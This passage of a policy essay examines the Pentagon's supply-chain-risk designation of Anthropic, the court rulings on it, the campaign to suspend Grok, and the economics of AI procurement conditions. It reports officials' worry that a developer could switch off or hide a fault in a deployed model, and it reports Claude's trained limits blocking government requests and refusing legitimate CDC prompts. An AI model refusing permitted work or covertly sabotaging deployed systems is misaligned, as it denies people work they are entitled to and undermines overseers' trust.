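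Lin also examined the security claims. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The company showed that it had no access to the model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government dropped the claim. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide a fault in a future version, but conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The remaining difference between Anthropic and other AI suppliers was that officials said they didn't trust it. Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that being stubborn over contract terms doesn't make a supplier an adversary.

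Anthropic didn't win everything, because Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reported that Justice Department lawyers had already told the court that contractors could use Claude in work for other customers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

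### The appeals court's ruling

On 25 September, 29 days after Lin's decision, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits it trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation that was under way, and concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that the model wouldn't perform when needed.

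*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026), by a lawyer at a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, describes how the judges disagreed over the statute. The majority reasoned that a company can "manipulate" a system without any bad motive, so the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a supply-chain risk.

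The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Its reasoning, reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had kept expanding its business with the company and acted only when negotiations failed. Henderson didn't reach this question because she thought the statute didn't authorise the exclusion.

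The two rulings can partly coexist, because a company can be "any person" without being "an adversary". The word "maliciously" applies to only one of the acts in the 2018 Act, which supports the majority's reading. But Henderson's warning is serious, since ordinary software licences contain many limits on use.

The judges' disagreement over motive is harder to reconcile. Katsas's timeline shows that the Pentagon could tolerate Anthropic's opinions and that Anthropic's refusal led to the break, but it doesn't show why the Pentagon went beyond ending the contract. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Michael's references to the press are strong evidence for Lin's view of why the Pentagon went further.

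Still, the Pentagon had a real operational worry. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander has good reason to refuse such an arrangement, even if the supplier is acting in good faith. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government, argues that a supplier's control over access creates a risk even without any intent to sabotage. That risk is a strong reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to bar other contractors from using the supplier in work where no such call would ever be needed.

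On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the designation under the 2018 Act remained in force.

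### What the Constitution protects

The law on contractors' speech comes mainly from two cases the Supreme Court decided in June 1996. Keen Umbehr, who hauled rubbish for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, had criticised the county commissioners, and they ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, the Court held that a government may not end a contract to punish a contractor for speech on matters of public concern. Judges weigh the speech against the government's interests as a customer. The government can also win by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway.

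*O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* extended the same protection to contractors punished for their political loyalties. The Illinois city had removed a company from its towing list after the owner refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign and supported his opponent. The Court let the owner's claim go ahead. The contractors in both cases already worked for the government, and *Umbehr* left open whether new bidders have the same protection.

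Lin thought *Umbehr*'s balancing test didn't fit Anthropic's case, because it applies when a government acts as a customer. Barring a company from every agency and telling other businesses to shun it goes well beyond what a customer can do. She added that Anthropic would have won under the test too.

A third case limits what a government can demand outside the contract. Congress had required organisations receiving federal HIV/AIDS funding to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of them feared this would alienate the people they were trying to help. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement, holding that a government may define what its money pays for but may not use that money to control what recipients say on their own account.

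Under this distinction, the Pentagon can insist on a model it may use for all lawful military purposes, but it can't make Anthropic endorse autonomous weapons or require Amodei to stop writing about them. Likewise, a public hospital in the United States could ask bidders for safety test results but not for a declaration that they support AI regulation.

These cases protect speech, so they don't stop a government from refusing a developer because its service made sexual images of children. The other limits, such as due process and the rule against regulating through purchases, still apply. A refusal based on a chatbot's politics would be easier to challenge. Branch notes that Musk marketed Grok as an "anti-woke" assistant, and xAI could argue that an agency that objected to this slant was punishing a viewpoint. An agency that suspends Grok should therefore base its decision on the images and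 not mention the slant.

### The letters about Grok

The coalition led by Public Citizen wrote to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, on 28 August 2025, 29 October 2025 and 2 February 2026. Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026) makes two legal arguments. The first is that Grok's racist, antisemitic and false output conflicts with the presidential order of July 2025, which requires federal models to be truthful and neutral. The second is that the sexual images prove xAI can't control Grok, and two of the office's memoranda require agencies to stop using an AI system whose risks they can't adequately reduce. The coalition asked the office to suspend Grok, investigate how it was approved, release its safety tests and explain the legal basis for keeping it.

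Branch makes a longer version of the argument in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*. He works for Public Citizen, so the essay isn't independent support. He argues that suspension would need no new law, because approval of an AI system always depends on current evidence, and that it wouldn't imply guilt. He answers the objection that every chatbot has faults by saying that faults elsewhere don't excuse Grok's. That is right about Grok's own defects, but a government that acted only against Grok would still have to explain why rival chatbots passed.

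The argument is weakest in moving from the public app to the government's version, because the memoranda concern the risks of an agency's own use. The request for safety tests is the best part of the letter, since the results would help show whether the two versions share a fault. Branch also reports that the Department of Energy was trying Grok at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, while the department's own inventory listed the testing and impact assessment as still "in-progress".

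The government's position must be inferred from what officials did and said elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told senators in September 2025 that government models must be "truth-seeking and accurate". Soon after the image scandal, Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks, including classified ones. Branch wrote on 18 February that nobody in the administration had clearly explained why Grok met the standard. Musk responded that he knew of no naked images of minors, that Grok makes images only when users ask, and that the company fixes faults at once.

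When the coalition sent its third letter, the budget office hadn't told agencies to stop using Grok. Branch suspects political influence. The documents don't prove it, since officials may have thought the images irrelevant to office work or never considered the matter. Agencies can move quickly when told to. On the day of Trump's post, the General Services Administration withdrew Anthropic's models from its shared AI service and the government's personnel office blocked Claude.

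### Safeguards against punishment and favouritism

Published criteria let a company know in advance what could lose it a contract. Anthropic had some warning, because in January Hegseth had ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" term. It could foresee losing the business, but not being labeled a security risk over terms the Pentagon had accepted for two years. Published criteria existed in Grok's case, but a phrase such as "truth-seeking" lets officials find fault with any model they dislike. A criterion would be harder to stretch if it applied only when a developer's service had made illegal sexual images of real people and outside tests showed that it still could.

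Someone other than the buyer should assess the risk. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it while negotiating with the company he was assessing. Someone in that position can honestly mistake a frustrating negotiation for a threat. The Energy Department was likewise assessing a tool, Grok, that it had already begun to use.

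Moving the assessment to another department would offer limited protection, because all departments answer to the same president, who had already announced the result in Anthropic's case. The Government Accountability Office answers to Congress and has already tested Claude and Grok. It could investigate, publish its findings and leave the decision to the agencies, much as Norway's Council on Ethics advised the central bank. States can also act as a check by reviewing federal designations before following them, as California does.

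Notice and a chance to reply would mainly have improved accuracy. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive Hegseth's 3 March determination until 19 March. By then officials had acted on the belief that the company could switch Claude off during an operation, a belief it could have corrected in a short letter. Hegseth might have gone ahead anyway, but on narrower grounds. According to Lin's order, the D.C. Circuit held earlier in 2026 that officials should have heard from the Chinese company Hesai before labelling it a military company, because they had shown no particular urgency. In Anthropic's case, the majority accepted notice after the event.

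xAI should get the same opportunity before any suspension. Musk claims that the company fixes faults at once. Testers could check that in a week, and a finding that it was false would be far more useful than another newspaper report.

Written reasons make it harder for officials to change their account later. On 17 March Michael warned in a court declaration that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in future versions, and Lin took this shift as evidence that the stated reason wasn't the real one. Hegseth had also asserted that no milder measure was available, without naming any he had considered. There is no written reason for keeping Grok, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was favouritism or a defensible judgement.

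An end date forces officials to review their decision. Lin describes the section 3252 designation as permanent, with 30 days for Anthropic to ask for reconsideration, whereas an ordinary debarment usually lasts up to three years. A suspension of Grok could end when outside testers found the fault gone. If nobody suspends Grok, March 2027, when the $0.42 offer expires, would be a natural time for the General Services Administration to publish a new assessment.

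Court review protected Anthropic within 17 days of its lawsuit, when Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. But court review mainly helps companies that the government excludes. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts have presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule, and an advocacy group also has to show that it was itself injured. Branch may be right that the budget office's memoranda oblige agencies to act, but the coalition would struggle to enforce them in court.

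The power to exclude suppliers should therefore come with a duty to consider using it. If anyone submits credible evidence that a supplier meets a published criterion, the assessor should have 60 days to recommend action, decline with reasons or ask for more evidence. Under this rule, an answer to the first Grok letter would have been due on 27 October 2025, two days before the coalition wrote again.

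The duty should also cover comparable suppliers. If officials think an opaque model could hide sabotage, they should examine every opaque model they buy. In Anthropic's case, this would have shown early on that the technical worry also applied to its competitors. Rivals and campaigners could file complaints just to harm a supplier, so the assessor should be able to quickly reject any complaint that offers no evidence on a published criterion.

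### Speed and secrecy

Security officials have reasonable objections to these proposals. A commander can't wait 60 days for an assessor while a system may be failing. Warning a hostile supplier gives it time to destroy evidence or plant a fault, and published reasons can reveal how an intelligence agency learned of the danger. Judges also defer to the military on operational risk because they know less about it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to lift the designation while the case went on, though it agreed that the case needed a speedy decision.

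Congress has already made some allowance for urgency and secrecy. Under the 2018 Act, an agency can delay notice when a national security interest is urgent, and section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses. The Anthropic case shows how officials can invoke these needs without much evidence of them. The government filed its whole record on the public docket in California, so secrecy hadn't prevented it from writing to the company earlier. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. Replacing a system takes time even when the danger is real, but if officials could keep using Claude for six months, they could probably have waited two weeks for the company to answer a four-page memo.

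Officials can also stop using a product without making a finding about its maker. The Pentagon decides when to install a new Claude model, so it could have refused updates at once and argued about the designation later. This doesn't work as well when a contractor has built the product into its own systems, where the Pentagon may not see it. In that case, an emergency exclusion that reaches subcontractors is justified if it is temporary.

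The safeguards could have a faster version for such cases. The periods below are proposals.

| Safeguard | Ordinary case | Urgent security case |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published | The same, with urgency as an additional written finding |
| Assessor | Reports before the decision | Confirms the decision within 90 days, or it lapses |
| Notice and reply | 30 days before exclusion | Within 10 days after exclusion |
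| Reasons | Published in full | Full version for the assessor and the court, summary for the company and the public |
| End date | Three years at most | 90 days, then the ordinary procedure |
| Court review | After the decision | At once, with the judge reading any secret evidence |
| Duty to act | Answer to a credible complaint within 60 days | Answer within 10 days |

Under these rules, the exclusion that Hegseth signed on 3 March would have lapsed on 1 June unless an outside assessor had confirmed it. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reconsidered the designation that week and upheld it. But the Pentagon was reviewing its own decision, and Anthropic complained that the government had been slow to tell it the result.

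## Estimating the effect on developers and the cost to the buyer

A condition on conduct elsewhere costs the buyer something whatever its purpose, and a buyer that wants influence also needs developers to respond. The health agency can roughly estimate the cost and the response before it publishes a tender. Its contract is worth 10 million euros a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. The contract would be about 0.02 per cent of that, or roughly two hours of OpenAI's revenue.

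### When complying pays

A developer that cares only about money will comply with a condition if

> m × S × p > C

S is the yearly value of the sales at stake, and m is the margin, the share of those sales left after the cost of serving the customer. The term p is how much complying raises the developer's chance of winning the sales, and C is how much complying adds to its yearly costs.

Suppose a serious safety programme costs $200 million a year and p is 1, meaning the developer is certain to win the sales if it complies and to lose them if it doesn't. At a 40 per cent margin, the programme pays for itself once $500 million of annual sales depend on it. That is 1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, or about fifty contracts the size of the health agency's.

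The health agency's own contract would earn the winner about 4 million euros a year at that margin. If complying raises bidder A's chance of winning from one in three to two in three, A should spend at most about 1.3 million euros a year on compliance. That would pay for testing the delivered model and for a small team to report its faults, but not for a new research department.

Because C covers only extra costs, a developer that already does most of what the agency wants will comply for a small contract. A developer that does none of it would face the highest extra costs, so it is the most likely to walk away. A single buyer's condition is therefore better at selecting developers that are already careful than at making others more careful.

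The margin is the hardest number to find. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) covers the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its public share offering. Adjusted operating profit was 10 per cent of revenue in the first half of the year, and at that margin the $200 million programme would need $2 billion of sales. But in the second quarter Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, the data-centre capacity that runs its models, which left 52 per cent of revenue. The 52 per cent figure is closer to what a developer loses when a customer leaves, since most salaries and research costs stay the same.

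A developer that loses a contract also still has to pay some of its compute bill. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed infrastructure deals worth $630 billion and can't cancel 70 per cent of them. A developer with idle capacity therefore loses nearly the full price of the contract. One that is short of capacity can sell the freed compute to another customer and loses almost nothing. The 40 per cent used here is a compromise between these cases.

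### How much governments spend

Leading developers seldom publish their sales to governments, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made some figures public. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. The Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements with the same ceiling that summer. A ceiling is the most a government may spend under an agreement, so actual sales could be much lower.

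The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises the executives' statements to the court. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue. The company thought hundreds of millions of dollars of its 2026 revenue depended on Pentagon work alone. It feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" if officials also stopped every defence contractor from doing business with it, according to the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

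The table compares these sums with the revenue of a developer of OpenAI's size. It counts one euro as one dollar and "multiple billions" as three billion.

| Sales at stake | Amount a year | Share of $50 billion | Profit at a 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The health agency's contract | $10 million | 0.02% | $4 million |
| A Pentagon agreement, spent evenly up to its ceiling | $100 million | 0.2% | $40 million |
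| Revenue Anthropic expected to lose at once | $150 million | 0.3% | $60 million |
| Fifty contracts like the health agency's | $500 million | 1% | $200 million |
| The loss Anthropic feared if defence contractors left too | $3 billion | 6% | $1.2 billion |

Even the Pentagon's full ceiling would not cover the cost of the safety programme, so a government that relies on its own purchases can expect to pay for modest changes at most. The exception is a developer with much lower revenue, since a $100 million contract would be a tenth of annual sales for a company that sells $1 billion a year.

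### Green buildings in California

The best evidence that public purchasing can change private behaviour comes from construction. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a points-based certificate. They examined whether nearby private developers, whom the rules didn't cover, adopted LEED anyway.

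Cities that pass such rules tend to be richer and greener than others, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Simcoe and Toffel used data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. They matched 26 cities that had adopted a rule with 180 similar cities that hadn't, based on population and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses. The adopting cities had 2.1 more private LEED registrations for each year since they adopted the rule. Simcoe and Toffel call this a 30 per cent increase, relative to an average total of 7.4 registrations per city over the whole period. Cities that only bordered an adopter had 12 per cent more registrations than their own matched group.

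The result is weaker in the analysis that follows the same cities over time. The effect in adopting cities was still positive but not statistically significant, while the effect in neighbouring cities remained significant. This is a reason to trust the direction of the finding more than its size.

They think the rules worked by breaking a deadlock. Builders were waiting for architects and contractors who knew LEED, and the architects and contractors were waiting for customers. A city's guaranteed demand gave both sides a reason to start, and more local professionals took the LEED exam. The rules didn't work better in greener cities, as they would have if they had worked mainly by making people aware of the standard.

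A similar deadlock may exist in AI. Few outside laboratories can test a large model well, partly because few customers pay for such tests. A few hundred public tenders a year that required them could support several laboratories. But Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their findings where the government buys a small share, where companies gain little directly from the standard, or where the standards are already mature. American governments accounted for 26 per cent of spending on building maintenance and repair, and LEED offices earned rents 3 to 5 per cent higher. Governments buy a far smaller share of AI, and it is unclear whether private customers pay more for a well-tested model. The third warning doesn't apply, because AI testing standards are still young.

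They also point out that a pass mark may lead companies that would have done better to settle for just passing, so a buyer could end up with more products that meet the standard and fewer that exceed it. Scoring bids on a sliding scale, as the health agency plans to do for safety, avoids most of this problem.

### A rule that covered the whole company

The cities' rules concerned buildings they were paying for. A closer precedent for judging conduct elsewhere is an order that President Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965. It required federal contractors to take active steps to hire minority workers at all their sites, including those that did no government work. Companies with at least 50 employees and a contract of at least $50,000 had to write a yearly plan for each site.

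Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) estimates the effect of the affirmative action rule for federal contractors, using differences in when companies became and stopped being contractors. Between 1978 and 2004, the black share of employees at a site rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after the rule first applied. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the company's last contract, when the rule no longer applied. Miller argues that earlier studies found smaller effects because their comparison groups included former contractors, whose workforces the rule had already changed.

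Miller thinks employers had invested in better ways of finding and judging applicants, and had no reason to abandon them when the contract ended. He can't rule out other causes, such as employers changing their minds about black workers. If he is right, a buyer of AI gets more lasting change by requiring a developer to build a process than by requiring a one-off result. A developer that has automated its tests for leaks of personal data will probably keep running them after the contract ends, because each run costs little.

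A later study, *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022), applied a similar method to the years 2000 to 2014 and found no effect on hiring or workforce make-up for any minority group. Even audits of randomly chosen companies made no difference, which the study takes as a sign of weak enforcement. Miller reports that in 2004, a peak year, officials reviewed about 1 per cent of the sites the rule covered. Another possible explanation is that many employers had already made the changes the rule could bring about.

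President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so future researchers may be able to see how many of the habits outlast it.

### What companies expect to lose

A condition's effect depends on what a developer expects to happen if it breaks the condition, and companies in the United States have had little to fear. Center for American Progress Action, a campaign group, cites Government Accountability Office figures on federal service contracts between 2014 and 2019. Contractors agreed to pay about $224 million in back wages over that period, but debarment followed in only 2 per cent of the cases in which the Labor Department found violations. The low rate may be reasonable, since many of these companies had presumably repaid their workers and posed no further risk, but it still weakens the deterrent. A developer that sees a 2 per cent chance of losing $500 million of sales expects to lose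 $4 million in profit, which gives it little reason to spend $200 million on safety.

Large suppliers may have even less to fear. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence*, found that military contractors' share prices fell significantly more than market movements would explain when the press reported a fraud investigation, an indictment or a suspension. Prices fell less for the 100 largest defence contractors than for the others, even after allowing for company size.

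This isn't direct proof that officials were lenient, because share prices reflect what investors expect. But investors had money at stake and evidently thought that a company the Pentagon relied on would suffer less. So few developers make the most capable models that buyers should expect the same doubt about any threat to exclude one. A buyer can make its threat more believable by naming a fallback supplier in advance and starting with a penalty it is clearly willing to impose, such as a lower score.

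### Why refusing to buy differs from selling shares

People often cite studies of divestment, in which investors sell a company's shares to put pressure on it, as evidence that refusing to deal with companies achieves nothing. *The Impact of Impact Investing*, by the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, makes the strongest version of this argument. When ethical investors sell, other investors buy the shares at a slightly lower price because they want a slightly higher return for holding more of the company than they would otherwise choose. The company's cost of capital, the return it must offer to raise money, rises by that small amount.

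How much divestment raises a company's cost of capital depends on how much of the market's money belongs to ethical investors, how large the companies they avoid are, and how easily other shares can replace the ones they avoid. With realistic numbers, Berk and van Binsbergen put the increase at less than half a basis point (0.005 percentage points). Half a basis point on the $100 billion that Tully expected Anthropic to raise from its share offering is $5 million a year. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that investors who want change should keep their shares and vote.

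Research on the Norwegian fund supports the same conclusion. Andreas Hoepner and Lisa Schopohl (2018), in *On the Price of Morals in Markets*, found that the companies excluded by the fund, and by Swedish state pension funds, did not earn unusual returns compared with the market. If exclusion had made it much more expensive for these companies to raise money, their shares should have earned more afterwards. The result suggests that excluding the companies cost the funds little, but it gives no sign that exclusion hurt the companies.

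Unlike an investor's refusal, a customer's refusal deprives the company of payments that it can replace only by finding another customer, perhaps at a lower price. The health agency's refusal would cost the winning bidder about 4 million euros a year in profit. That is nearly as much as the $5 million that half a basis point would cost Anthropic, but it would result from the decision of one mid-sized public body rather than of ethical investors across the whole stock market.

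An agency that refuses to buy still withholds only a small share of a developer's revenue. Its advantage over a shareholder who sells shrinks when the developer is short of capacity, because another customer then takes the agency's place, much as another investor buys the shareholder's shares. The agency's other advantage is that it can write terms such as safety tests into the contract, whereas a shareholder who wants them has to win a vote.

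### What the designation did to Anthropic

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is the closest thing to an experiment on how a leading AI developer responds to this kind of pressure. The Pentagon wanted the company to relax its limits, while a safety-minded buyer would want it to add some, but the company faced the same choice between changing its conduct and losing sales.

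Anthropic had already made the easy concessions for the ordinary prospect of more business. The threat of designation put far more money at stake, but Anthropic made no further public concessions on the last two limits.

One reason is that C isn't always a sum of money. Anthropic told the court that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose" of the company. Its staff might also have left, and its private customers might have trusted it less. Anthropic says it had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, more than its Pentagon agreement could have paid.

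The designation hurt Anthropic's business. The California court records that more than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic's sales grew despite the designation. Outlook Business' *Anthropic has signed a massive deal with Google and Broadcom* (2026) reports that in April the company's annualised revenue passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The number of business customers spending more than $1 million a year doubled to over 1,000 in less than two months, a period that included the designation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz still calls the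 quarter disappointing, but blames stronger rivals and unpopular models rather than the Pentagon.

These figures don't prove that the designation was harmless. A court blocked most of the measures on 26 March, demand for AI was booming, and nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without the designation. The company's own estimates also call for caution, because it had reason to emphasize the harm in court and play it down to customers. It told the court that billions were at risk if the full restrictions stood. In early March it had told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected, because it read the designation as covering only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Both statements can be true, since they describe different versions of the ban.

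Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" in a message to staff that leaked, and later apologised for its tone. Hegseth had already told him that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Competition thus makes it easy for a buyer that wants weaker safeguards to find the one willing developer it needs. It also helps a buyer that wants stronger safeguards, provided at least one capable developer will accept its terms.

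### Reputation and copied standards

A government's judgement of a developer can influence customers who don't sell to the government. A bank that can't test a model itself, for example, may reasonably copy the decision of a health agency that can. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from its dispute with the Pentagon, however the litigation ends, and said that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection. Companies list risks generously in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows that Anthropic thought such harm possible but doesn't show how large it was.

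How much a finding affects a developer's other customers probably depends on how well the government explains it. Private customers had little reason to think the Pentagon's designation reflected on Claude's quality, because the published dispute was about contract terms and politics. A published finding that a developer had hidden a data leak from a hospital would matter to any company with confidential records. If this is right, the written reasons that protect developers from unfair treatment also give the buyer more influence.

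Other governments can copy a condition too. The Bloomberg Government commentary on California's order predicts that fifty states could soon have fifty standards, and it is right that standards can conflict. A developer that accepts a federal demand for "any lawful use" may be unable to sign a state form promising limits on surveillance, unless it maintains two versions of its terms. California's certifications apply only to contracts with the state government, however, so the commentary exaggerates when it says that the state's standard will control access to the world's fourth-largest economy. It also gives no figure for what the state spends on AI.

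### Buying together

Health agencies could solve this by acting together, since fifty could justify a programme that one can't. European law lets public bodies run a joint tender, including across borders, or buy through a central body that negotiates for all of them. During the Covid-19 pandemic the European Commission negotiated vaccine contracts for every EU member state. The General Services Administration's AI deals already work this way for American federal agencies.

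If three developers comply and share the $500 million of sales equally, each sells about $167 million and earns about $67 million, a third of the programme's $200 million cost. For all three to cover that cost, buyers would need to offer $1.5 billion a year, or 150 contracts like the health agency's. If the programme cost $20 million, fifteen such contracts would be enough. Joint purchasing is therefore most useful for conditions that a group of buyers can afford but a single buyer cannot.

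The agencies can get much of the benefit of a joint tender without holding one if they use the same wording and accept the same tests. If preparing evidence for one agency's criterion costs a developer $500,000, preparing it for fifty different criteria would cost $25 million, while preparing it for one shared criterion would cost little more than $500,000. A shared criterion therefore gives the developer a stronger reason to comply and makes it easier for smaller companies to bid.

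Each agency would still prefer the others to bear the cost. If the careful developer's bid is 2 million euros higher, an agency that buys the cheaper product benefits from any improvement in the industry without paying for it. A shared minimum weight for safety would limit this. Joint action also makes mistakes more harmful. A developer that unfairly loses one tender can win the next, but one that fifty agencies unfairly exclude together may leave the public sector, and the agencies will then have fewer bidders. The agencies should share evidence and wording but score bids separately, unless they can also provide a proper appeal.

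### What the condition costs the buyer

The developer passes some of its costs on to the buyer through higher prices, but a condition that covers the developer's whole business may add little to the buyer's bill. A $200 million programme is 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. If OpenAI passed on the full cost evenly to all its customers, the health agency would pay about 40,000 euros more a year. A test made only for the agency would cost less in total, but the agency would pay for all of it.

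Excluding bidders raises the price the agency pays. Suppose each bid for the four-year contract is equally likely to fall anywhere between 36 and 44 million euros. The lowest bid will average 38 million with three bidders, 38.7 million with two, and 40 million with one. Excluding A alone therefore costs the agency about 700,000 euros on average, while a rule that removes both A and C costs 2 million. If B finds out that it is the only bidder left, it can ask for 44 million. The agency should avoid revealing how many bidders remain, and should estimate before the tender how many developers its condition would rule out.

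The cost of switching suppliers mid-contract is harder to estimate. When federal agencies dropped Claude in February and March 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services had to ask its staff which of their work depended on it, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause projects that used the model. Trade associations told the court that contractors might have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The costs also fell on companies that had not provoked the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that the design software company Figma, which had built AI features for federal customers on Claude, warned investors that it might lose government sales if it couldn't find a suitable replacement.

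Bidder C would be in Figma's position if the agency excluded A after signing. The agency can reduce the damage by requiring every bidder to show, during the trial, that its assistant can run on a second developer's model. That requirement raises the bidder's costs, because it has to test and maintain both. It also makes a later threat to exclude either developer more believable.

Each exclusion leaves the government more dependent on the developers that remain. An agency with four suppliers can drop one and still bargain, but an agency that drops one of two has to accept the other's price and terms, including those on safety. A government that excludes a developer for bad conduct should therefore want to readmit it once it has reformed, for competition as well as fairness.

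The largest cost may be a weaker tool. Suppose 5,000 staff use the assistant, and the best model saves each person five minutes a day more than the second best. Over 220 working days a year, that is about 92,000 hours. At 40 euros an hour, that time is worth 3.7 million euros a year, or nearly 15 million over the contract, far more than the price difference between the bids. The Pentagon seems to have faced such a loss. The California court noted that, while defending the designation, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, in sensitive settings.

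The gap may also be zero. The best model on a difficult benchmark isn't necessarily better at summarising patient notes, and another developer may release a better one within a few months. The agency can measure the gap by giving its own staff both assistants for a week before it decides how much safety is worth.

Safeguards can also make a tool less useful. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked to adapt the model to the agency's mission. A health agency that gives points for caution could have the same problem with questions about overdoses or infectious diseases. It can check for this during the trial by asking each assistant a few hundred legitimate but sensitive questions, counting the refusals, and scoring them along with the safety tests.
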